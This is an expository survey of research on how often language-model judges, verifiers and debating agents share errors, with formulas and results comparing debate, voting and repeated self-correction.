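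Mistakes on such problems can still coincide. When several models failed a question from MATH, a set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Although the strings gave no basis for choosing, the choices of some pairs of models were correlated by as much as 0.35. Models must therefore share habits in how they choose, as well as knowledge and misconceptions.

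### Nine judges and two effective votes

The effective sample size expresses correlation as a number of independent votes. Suppose each of *n* votes has variance *v* (a measure of how much it varies), and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together. The average of the votes then has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent votes has a variance of *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

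*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges whose errors are unrelated provide nine independent votes. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, they provide the equivalent of five, and at 0.44 they provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. Adding judges cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.44.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the errors of nine models were. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies, they were worth 2.0.

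The panel got 72.0% of the main task right, while its best member got 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

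Kohli counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people had chosen, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. The judges may have a broader idea of what counts as a contradiction. Even then, adding another judge with the same idea would not help the panel, but the result may not generalize to tasks with clearer answers.

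Newer models checking a different kind of work made errors that overlapped less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers of other agents' work. The sets of items they got wrong overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

Two verifiers' errors can be correlated even when their overlap is low. If overlap means the shared errors as a fraction of all the errors made by either verifier, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 28% of the time would overlap by about 16%. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independence predicts only 5%, so 16% would indicate a substantial correlation. The verifiers also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 was strict about code, often treating optional conditions as requirements. A strict verifier's false alarms cannot overlap with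 a lenient verifier's false acceptances, so the overlap in all errors is a poor measure of how often both miss the same fault.

### Why repeated checks lose their value

Some systems accept an answer only after it passes several checks. If each check independently accepts 30% of wrong answers, only 0.24% of them pass five checks in a row. But some wrong answers are more convincing than others, and the ones that pass the early checks are the most likely to pass the later ones.

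*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much this matters. In one example, half of the generator's answers are right. Each check accepts all the right answers and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. The verdicts of two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, at a correlation of 0.3 |
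|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If some wrong answers pass every check, reliability has a ceiling. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 of 100 answers are wrong and 5 of those always pass. Even after unlimited checks, the system accepts those 5 along with the 50 right answers, so at most about 91% of the answers it accepts are right. The theory explains how shared blind spots limit repeated checks, but Han tested it only on synthetic data, which doesn't show how large those blind spots are in practice.

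### When every agent is wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that combines models by returning one of their answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that chooses a model for each question). If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, because none of the models' answers to those questions is right. For example, if all the models are wrong on 8 of 100 questions, even a perfect router gets at most 92 right.

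Researchers more often report the correlation between pairs of models, but that correlation does not determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the errors of every pair are independent, so any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. At least three patterns fit these conditions. In every row below, the questions that exactly one model gets wrong are divided equally among the three models, and those that exactly two get wrong are divided equally among the three pairs.

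| None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong (β) | Limit, 1 − β | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

The pairwise correlation is zero in every row, but the share of questions that all the models get wrong is zero, an eighth or a quarter, depending on the row. The majority vote is most accurate in the row with the lowest limit. So β does not predict how well a vote will do, although it determines how well a perfect choice among the answers could do.

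*CO · FAILURE* (September 2026) withdrew, after an audit, the substantial values of β that Chen had reported in June. Those values came from problems that every tested model appeared to fail. On MATH-500, these were 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), across 67 models from 21 providers. On competitive programming, they were 5 of 63 problems (7.9%), across 18 models. All 17 mathematical failures were evaluation errors. Sixteen came from faulty grading, such as a reference answer of "x=5" that no response could match, and one came from a truncated answer.

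The corrected β for MATH-500 is 0 of 330, meaning that each problem was solved by at least one model. The same was true of the programming problems once the graders accepted all valid outputs. The only remaining question that every model got wrong was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and raters judged it ambiguous. Grading errors therefore accounted for almost all the failures that the 67 models had appeared to share.

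Even with the correction, a small group of agents may not always include one that is right. Removing models from a group can only raise β or leave it unchanged, so three agents may all fail much more often than 67 do. Even if there were no failures in 330 questions, the true rate could be about 1%. But for a large and varied group on these benchmarks, the main difficulty is knowing which answer to trust. In Chen's June tests, four routers gained almost nothing over always using the best single model.

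The limit also applies only to methods that select one of the agents' first answers. *CO · FAILURE* counts debate among the methods that β restricts, which is correct only if a debate must end with one of those answers. Suppose three agents say that the tank from the earlier example holds 100, 90 and 80 litres. No vote can return 120, but a critic can point out the mistake, and the generator can then calculate a new answer. A critic could also supply a counterexample, a document or the output of a program.

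*one axis no brake* reports multiple-choice experiments on groups in which most agents began with a wrong answer. Adding more agents, more varied models or a stronger member did not fix the problem, but adding information before the agents revised their answers helped. Agents that share an error may still fail to raise a useful objection.

### What makes errors less alike

Errors are much less correlated across different models than across repeated answers from one model. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. With three answers per vote, the mixed group averaged 2.7 points higher in accuracy. This gain depended on the models being similarly accurate. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal strength, a majority vote on hard questions averaged 10 points below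 the trio's best member.

Choosing a model from another family has a smaller effect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged the same claims. If two checkers accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

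A more accurate second checker can be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first checker's. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims (an invented rate). If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. At a correlation of 0.36, that share is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share to 8.2%. Replacing one checker with one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

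Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, using a type of classifier that reads the models' internal states. When the two classifiers came from different families instead of the same one, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Disagreement between the two classifiers revealed about 40% of the better one's errors with either type. These classifiers gave verdicts without reasoning or written objections, so critics that investigate a claim might do better.

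A developer's name may be a poor guide to which models will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to compare models' responses. Two models' responses to the same open-ended prompt compress better together than separately if they share wording and structure. After adjusting for length and for how often each character appeared, the researchers chose groups of five models with the most different responses. On unrelated benchmarks, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models by how much their responses differed in meaning did not have this effect.

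Changing the form of the task can also help, even with a single model. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications, precise logical statements of what a program should do. For one task, the correct specification appeared in 5 of 30 attempts and the same wrong one appeared in 8, so a vote chose the wrong one. Dai and colleagues therefore built two formal languages for each task, designed so that a correct specification needed a different structure in each. The model wrote specifications in both, and the system accepted one only if a program proved it equivalent to a version in the other language.

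On a standard set of programming tasks, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 21.9% of the time across the two languages, compared with 25.2% within one ordinary language. On a harder set, the figures were 5.7% and 10.1%. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative method on the standard set, and 42.9% higher on the harder set. But the system accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the standard tasks and 8.8% of the harder ones, while a vote accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%. Many of the vote's extra accepted specifications were wrong, because the first attempts contained a correct specification for only 39.2% of the standard tasks and 13.0% of the harder ones.

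The errors of ordinary programs seem to be the least correlated with those of language models. The scores in Dong's test on tables of scientific data imply a correlation of about 0.07 between the program's misses and the language model's, compared with about 0.31 between the two language models in Song's main comparison. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the method of checking can matter more than changing the model.

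Checking an answer by running a program adds less independence if the model that wrote the answer also decides what the program should test. Alwani and Wang, in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, report a false acceptance rate of 13.8% on MATH-500 when one model wrote both the solution and the checks. The rate rose from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest. A single automatic checker can also repeat its mistakes across answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question, which made the eight equivalent to only 1.7 independent samples. The errors were most alike when the verifier had to interpret expressions such as fractions and square roots.

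Reviewers can also share faulty evidence, like the misleading comment that every model trusted in one of the code reviews described earlier. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a system that acts if two of three reviewers approve. When the reviewers shared faulty evidence, changing only their model labels reduced unsafe approvals from 97.3% to 96.8%. Giving the reviewers separate routes to the evidence reduced unsafe approvals to 6.7%. The programmers chose how the simulated reviewers would fail, so these numbers illustrate the danger but don't estimate its size in real systems.

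### Testing critics on the generator's own errors

Most of these studies compare how models answer the same questions or judge the same claims. A critic has a different task because it sees the generator's answer. It may recognise a mistake that it would have made itself, but it could also be more likely to accept the mistake because it would have made it too. The relevant measure is how often the critic misses the errors that the generator actually makes.

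*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring this with questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers and how convincing each model's mistakes were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

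Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model repeated the original error 79% of the time. It worked better to have the model name a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then have a fresh run look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

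Medical images may be especially hard to check, because a critic often has to find the same detail that the generator misread, whereas a critic of a mathematical proof can test a written step. More capable generators may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger generators made fewer superficial mistakes and that verifiers detected a smaller share of their wrong answers. Tests that use planted errors or older models' mistakes could therefore overstate how well critics catch the errors of current models.

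*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the quantity to measure as 1 − Pr[both miss]/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the first agent misses a fault. If a generator leaves an error uncorrected on 10 of 100 questions and the critic misses 6 of those errors, the critic catches 1 − 6/10, or 40%, of them.

For a decisive test, researchers would collect errors that current models make naturally and have people confirm them, since grading faults distorted Chen's first analysis. They would show each error to a fresh copy of the model that made it, another model from its family, models from other families and critics with tools. They would also include correct answers to measure false alarms, and would count an error as caught only if the critic identified the actual fault. To use invented numbers, if a fresh copy missed 60% of the errors and an equally accurate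 model from another family missed 55%, using a different family would add little. If the other model missed only 25% without raising more false alarms, there would be a strong case for using different models.

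## Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

A vote already removes many of the mistakes that agents do not share. Discussion requires agents to read each other's answers too, so it is worthwhile only if it produces more right answers than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

In the earlier test by Ferreira and colleagues, a three-round debate among three agents tied with a vote over nine answers on grade-school math. They also tied on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, where a single agent averaged 69.9%, debate 76.5% and the vote 76.8%. On CommonsenseQA, the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%.

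When agents changed their answers during debate, the changes helped almost twice as often as they hurt. But voting over nine independent answers improved accuracy at least as much as debate did, and most of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Across ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed level.

Mixing models did not change the result. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4%, and a vote over nine answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. Debate had a significant lead in only one arrangement. It won by 2.8 points on MMLU with a five-agent team that included the weakest of four models twice. One such win among about twenty comparisons could easily be chance.

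Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may have made debate look worse in other studies. Long debates exceeded the software's text limit, so some agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed the fault and by 0.06 points afterwards.

Another way to measure what discussion adds is to compare it with agents revising their answers alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave ten copies of a small model three rounds to answer each question. In the second and third rounds, the agents revised their answers alone, after reading their peers' reasoning, or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote then decided the final answer. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts awkward numbers into school math problems, and a set of difficult MMLU subjects.

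| Accuracy (%) | Revised alone | Read unrelated reasoning | Read peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Reading peers' reasoning never gave the best result, although it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as revising alone. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. The test may also have underrated discussion, because the software cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens and may have removed the step that mattered.

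Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined how often published results hold up under a fairer comparison, using 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system had beaten a single attempt and could also be compared with a baseline that drew several samples. In 53 of those cases, it did not beat that baseline. On average, multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points below baselines that drew several samples and 1.2 points below baselines that matched some resource, such as the number of model calls. One of the nine studies gave a single agent as many thinking tokens as a whole team. There, the multi-agent systems trailed by 0.7 points on average but were ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons.

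These averages do not describe the whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The audit also includes positive results. In work by Wunderlich and colleagues, multi-agent systems led by about two points at roughly comparable cost. A method from Ke and colleagues beat its own baselines by 8.9 points but fell 2.4 points behind when other researchers audited it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. Given the margin of error, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better than voting. Replacing the peers' messages with messages about other questions lowered debate's accuracy only to 55.0%, so the content of the discussion seems to have mattered little.

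### What has to happen for discussion to help

In the earlier example of the martingale theorem, an agent had a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Reading a peer's answer left its expected belief in the right answer at 0.6. Now suppose the agent recognises a right answer when it reads one, and counts it twice. With probability 0.6 the peer is right and the agent's belief rises to 5/7. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

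0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63.

If the agent instead counts every answer twice, right or wrong, the expected belief is 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/7, which is 0.6 again. Trusting peers more does not help unless the agent trusts right answers more than wrong ones.

As described earlier, an agent's own checking raises its expected belief in the right answer only if the checking favours that answer more strongly than the agent already did. Zhao and colleagues show that recovering a right answer that a vote would reject requires more than this. In the earlier example, four agents say that 2,047 is prime and a fifth replies that 23 × 89 = 2,047. To side with the fifth agent, a reader with no prior leaning must give the multiplication more weight than the majority's three extra votes, as any agent that checks it should.

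The multiplication helps even though it gives the other agents no new information, since each could have found the factor 23 alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent starts with the same evidence, messages cannot add to what an ideal reasoner would already know. But real models are not ideal reasoners, so they can benefit from being given a factor, which takes much less work to check than to find.

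Discussion has a clearer chance to improve on a vote when agents hold different evidence, since a vote cannot combine facts held by different agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which the evidence shared by all five agents pointed to the wrong option, while the evidence divided among them pointed to the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about the same amount of computation. But guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, and debate scored 24.8% when the messages came from other puzzles. A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%. These results show no sign that the agents combined their evidence. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of puzzles.

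An outside check, such as running a program, can also produce a real gain if it is more likely to accept a right change than a wrong one. It also helps when the agents' errors are less correlated, but the mixed-team results in the test by Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a vote can provide that benefit without discussion.

### Teaching agents which answers to trust

If confident agents are right more often than hesitant ones, an agent can weight its peers' answers by their confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that the expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained two small models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to take their peers' stated confidence into account.

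Across eight sets of questions, debate between the trained agents beat a majority vote by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But the debate used 25 responses, from five agents over five rounds, while the vote used only five, apparently from the untrained model. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to pick the right answer from their peers' responses but not rewarded for accurate confidence. When both kinds of agent started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added about 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. The confidence reward therefore seems to help debate, but the results do not show that debate would beat a majority vote over 25 responses.

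Liu and colleagues trained a model to judge between conflicting solutions. The model first solved a mathematics problem several times. The researchers then showed it two of its solutions in random order, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common. They rewarded the model if its next answer was right. Copying the first solution or the one with the more common answer would often fail, so the model had to work out which solution was sound to earn the reward reliably.

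For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B only to solve problems alone. Five agents trained that way scored 0.6 points lower after one round of debate than by a vote on their first answers, averaged over four mathematics tests. Five agents that had also trained on debates scored 4.9 points higher with debate than with the vote (61.6% against 56.7%). For two smaller models, debate led by 1.7 and 3.5 points. This is some of the best evidence that agents can learn to use one another's reasoning, because the same trained model produced both the vote and the debate.

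The debate still used ten responses, while the vote used five. Liu and colleagues also report votes by the trained Qwen3-8B with 32 answers per problem on three of the tests and four on the other, which averaged 65.0%. A vote over ten answers would probably score between 56.7% and 65.0%, which could be better or worse than the debate.

Zhao and colleagues allowed each method 20 responses, though debate still involved more reading. Over eight sets of questions, ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. Most of that lead came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of only 0.8 points.

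Debate gained most over voting when the agents' first answers often included a right answer that lost the vote. In a separate test, the researchers kept the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence that accompanied them. Correct evidence made the model more likely to choose the right answer, so it was not just counting how many agents gave each answer. But evidence can help an outvoted answer win only if some agent has proposed that answer. To make that more likely, the researchers created many slightly altered versions of the model and chose a team whose members found right answers to different questions. On the morality questions, a team chosen this way scored 63.3% after debate.

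Knowing when to hold a debate may be as useful as improving it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared a three-answer vote with a two-agent debate on 300 questions that each required several facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers but made 37 of its right answers wrong. When all three votes differed, debate corrected 16 answers and made only 2 wrong. When at least two votes agreed, it corrected 31 and made 35 wrong. Debating only after a three-way split would therefore avoid most of the new errors but miss two-thirds of the corrections. This rule beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance.

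### Conformity

An agent that cannot tell which reasons are good may follow the majority or whichever peer sounds most certain. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) looked for this in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups tested. With two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, it fell from 58.2% to 50.2%, even though Llama, the stronger model, held the majority. Three Llama agents lost only 4.4 points, so replacing one with the weaker Mistral seems to have increased the loss by about 3.6 points. The increase was similar on MMLU and GSM8K.

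In a group with one agent of each kind, however, debate raised accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K, apparently because the strongest agent, GPT-4o-mini, brought the others closer to its own level. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2%, so a user who knew it was the best model would have done better to ask only that one.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Qwen agents that read their peers' reasoning on MMLU-Hard agreed more than agents that revised alone, but their accuracy was six points lower. On average, 90.1% of the agents that read their peers' reasoning gave the most common answer, compared with 81.7% of those that revised alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debates ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled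 much more often after a debate.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard had a different cause. Its agents abandoned correct answers 70.0% of the time after reading their peers, but they ended up agreeing less than when they revised alone. Reading unrelated reasoning also lowered the model's score. The long added text seems to have confused it, which would make discussion harmful even without pressure to agree.

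A simple formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why discussion is more likely to lower accuracy when agents are already good. Let *p* be the agents' average accuracy, *r* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right after a round of discussion, and *s* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The round changes average accuracy by (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*, so it raises accuracy only if *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *s*).

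On GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured *r* at 18.8% and *s* at 6.9% for Qwen, which puts the break-even point at 73%. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, the rates were 15.8% and 21.4%, and the break-even point was 42%. A single Llama agent was right 46.0% of the time, which is above that point, so discussion would be expected to lower accuracy slightly. The formula assumes that *r* and *s* stay the same however many peers are right. Conformity breaks that assumption, because an agent with the right answer is more likely to abandon it when its peers are wrong.

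### Hostile, friendly and evidence-bound roles

An obvious remedy for conformity is to tell agents to disagree. Qian tested such instructions with recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 questions about political and social issues. At each turn, an agent was told to seek common ground, stay neutral or stress-test its peer's position. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to seek common ground, depending on the group, but in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to stress-test. Another model that read the replies without seeing the instructions mostly confirmed these reports.

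Qian found that each agent's first and last choices were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Instructing agents to be hostile can therefore produce a transcript full of disagreement without changing any agent's position. But these were opinion questions with no right answer, and Qian did not measure whether debate improved the answers. The result also doesn't show how often agents would give up a wrong answer to a factual question after a sound objection. The tone could also change from turn to turn within a debate, so the final positions do not isolate the effect of a hostile debate.

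Assigning personalities may make small models less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues gave each of three agents an unconventional role, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without roles. More varied personalities reduced it less, but still did no better than debate without roles. Stronger models lost less accuracy, so the effect may be small in current systems.

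Assigning an agent a role works better when the instructions specify what a disagreement must contain. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one agent review code and a second criticise the review, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the reviews on 100 real code changes using F1, which combines the share of human reviewers' comments that the agents also made with the share of the agents' comments that matched a human one. The first version of this setup scored 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer.

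Two cases showed what had gone wrong. In one, the critic accepted the reviewer's vague suspicions and added another, which filled the review with weak comments. In the other, the critic pointed out a real fault, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Both agents had instructions to reach a consistent review, and agreeing was the easiest way to do that.

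Qiu and Gill then changed only the instructions. The critic could agree, disagree by citing code that contradicted a comment, or raise a concern that it could not support with code. The reviewer had to revise any comment that the critic contradicted with code. If the critic raised an unsupported concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted its comment, then keep or drop the comment accordingly. The score rose to 0.533, above the 0.503 for two reviewers who worked independently.

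The result fits the belief example, since a citation gives the reader a reason to give one objection more weight than another. But the test was small, and Qiu and Gill appear to have diagnosed the faults and measured the improvement on the same 100 changes. They also compared methods by the number of agents instead of tokens. Reporting a real fault counts as a mistake in the score if no human reviewer mentioned it.

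### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give every method the same budget and vary only what agents can see of their peers. Researchers have already run parts of it. Bertalanič and Fortuna withheld all peer messages, and Qian describes a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues that compared agents that reflected alone, agents that saw only their peers' positions, and agents that saw their peers' full reasoning.

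For each question, researchers would draw one set of first answers and copy it into four conditions:

1. Each agent revises its answer without seeing its peers.
2. Each agent sees its peers' final answers but not their reasons.
3. Each agent sees the answers and the reasons.
4. Each agent sees the answers, with reasoning about another question in place of the real reasons.

A fifth condition would skip revision and use the whole token budget for a larger vote. The budget has to count the tokens agents read as well as those they write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question takes 200 tokens, each response takes 300, and five agents answer once and revise twice. Reading the question and writing a response 15 times uses 7,500 tokens. In each of the two revision rounds, every agent also reads four responses, which adds 12,000 tokens in total. The same 19,500 tokens would cover 39 independent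 answers at 500 tokens each, so a fair comparison needs a vote over 39 answers rather than 15. Conditions that involve less reading would use the leftover tokens for extra answers in their final vote.

If agents that see their peers' reasons score 79%, while agents that see only answers and the large vote both score 74% (invented numbers again), the reasons add five points. If both groups of agents score 79% and the vote still scores 74%, the benefit comes from knowing what the peers concluded, and their arguments add nothing. Researchers should also report separately the questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer but was outvoted, because good reasons should help most there. The controlled tests so far have mostly used small models, so the experiment should include current leading models and questions they still often get wrong.

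## Whether rounds of criticism and repair converge on correct answers

A vote ends once the agents have answered, but criticism and repair can continue for as many rounds as the budget allows. Extra rounds are worth the money only if they correct more wrong answers than they create. For a wrong answer to be corrected, the critic has to detect that it is wrong, locate the error and explain it. The generator then has to accept the criticism and fix the error without introducing new ones.

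Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a critic reviews 100 wrong answers (the numbers are invented). It rejects 80 of them and correctly explains the fault in 60. The generator accepts 50 of those explanations and reaches a right answer in 40 cases. No step fails more than a quarter of the time, but 60 of the answers are still wrong. Suppose the critic also reviews 100 right answers and objects to 15. The generator accepts 6 of those objections and ends up with a wrong answer in 5 cases.

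### A model of repeated repair

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before a round, *a* the share of right answers that the round breaks, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The share that are right afterwards is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

In the example above, *a* is 5% and *b* is 40%. If 70% of the answers are right at the start, 66.5% of all answers stay right after one round and another 12% become right, so accuracy rises to 78.5%. The next two rounds raise it to 83.2% and 85.7%, and it eventually approaches 89%. If *a* is instead 20% and *b* is 30%, accuracy falls from 70% to 65% after one round and then towards 60%.

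The long-run level is *b*/(*a* + *b*), the same break-even point as for discussion in the previous section. At that level, a round breaks as many answers as it fixes. Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.55 in the first case.

Accuracy settles at the same long-run level wherever it starts. With *a* at 5% and *b* at 40%, a generator that begins at 95% also ends up at 89%, so criticism that helps a weak generator can harm a strong one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model by asking eight older language models the same questions again for five rounds, showing them only their previous answer. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted later accuracy. When the researchers changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still settled at the same level. Wang,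 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, found that the predicted level differed from the actual one by an average of 2.9 percentage points for a small reasoning model on five sets of mathematics problems.

Zhang gave open models one round of self-review, and two results show how much the starting point matters. The table's third row comes from *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compares the first and final answers in a run of ChatEval, a multi-agent discussion system.

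| | Right at first | *a* | *b* | Right afterwards | *b*/(*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school math | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% | 87% |
| ChatEval, school math | 94.3% | 10.3% | 28.6% | 86.3% | 74% |

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started above its long-run level. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.9% on the same test in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, so many of its first answers here probably failed because of their format or a length limit, not bad reasoning. This makes its gain in accuracy less impressive.

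### Why later rounds fix less

The model assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant. Even then, each round gains less than the one before, because fewer wrong answers remain to fix. In practice *b* usually falls too, because agents fix the easiest faults first.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested repeated repair on 257 short programming problems. Seven models each wrote a program, received the error message if it failed its tests, and had up to four chances to repair it. On average, they solved 66.0% of the problems at the first attempt and 87.5% after the repairs. The four rounds fixed 45%, 19%, 13% and 4% of the programs that were still failing. If every round had fixed 45%, the models would have solved 97% of the problems. They repaired about 77% of the errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of the programs that ran and gave the wrong output.

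Without outside feedback, the gains can end even sooner. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models that kept revising their own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass. The researchers recommend using the computation for fresh attempts or outside checks instead.

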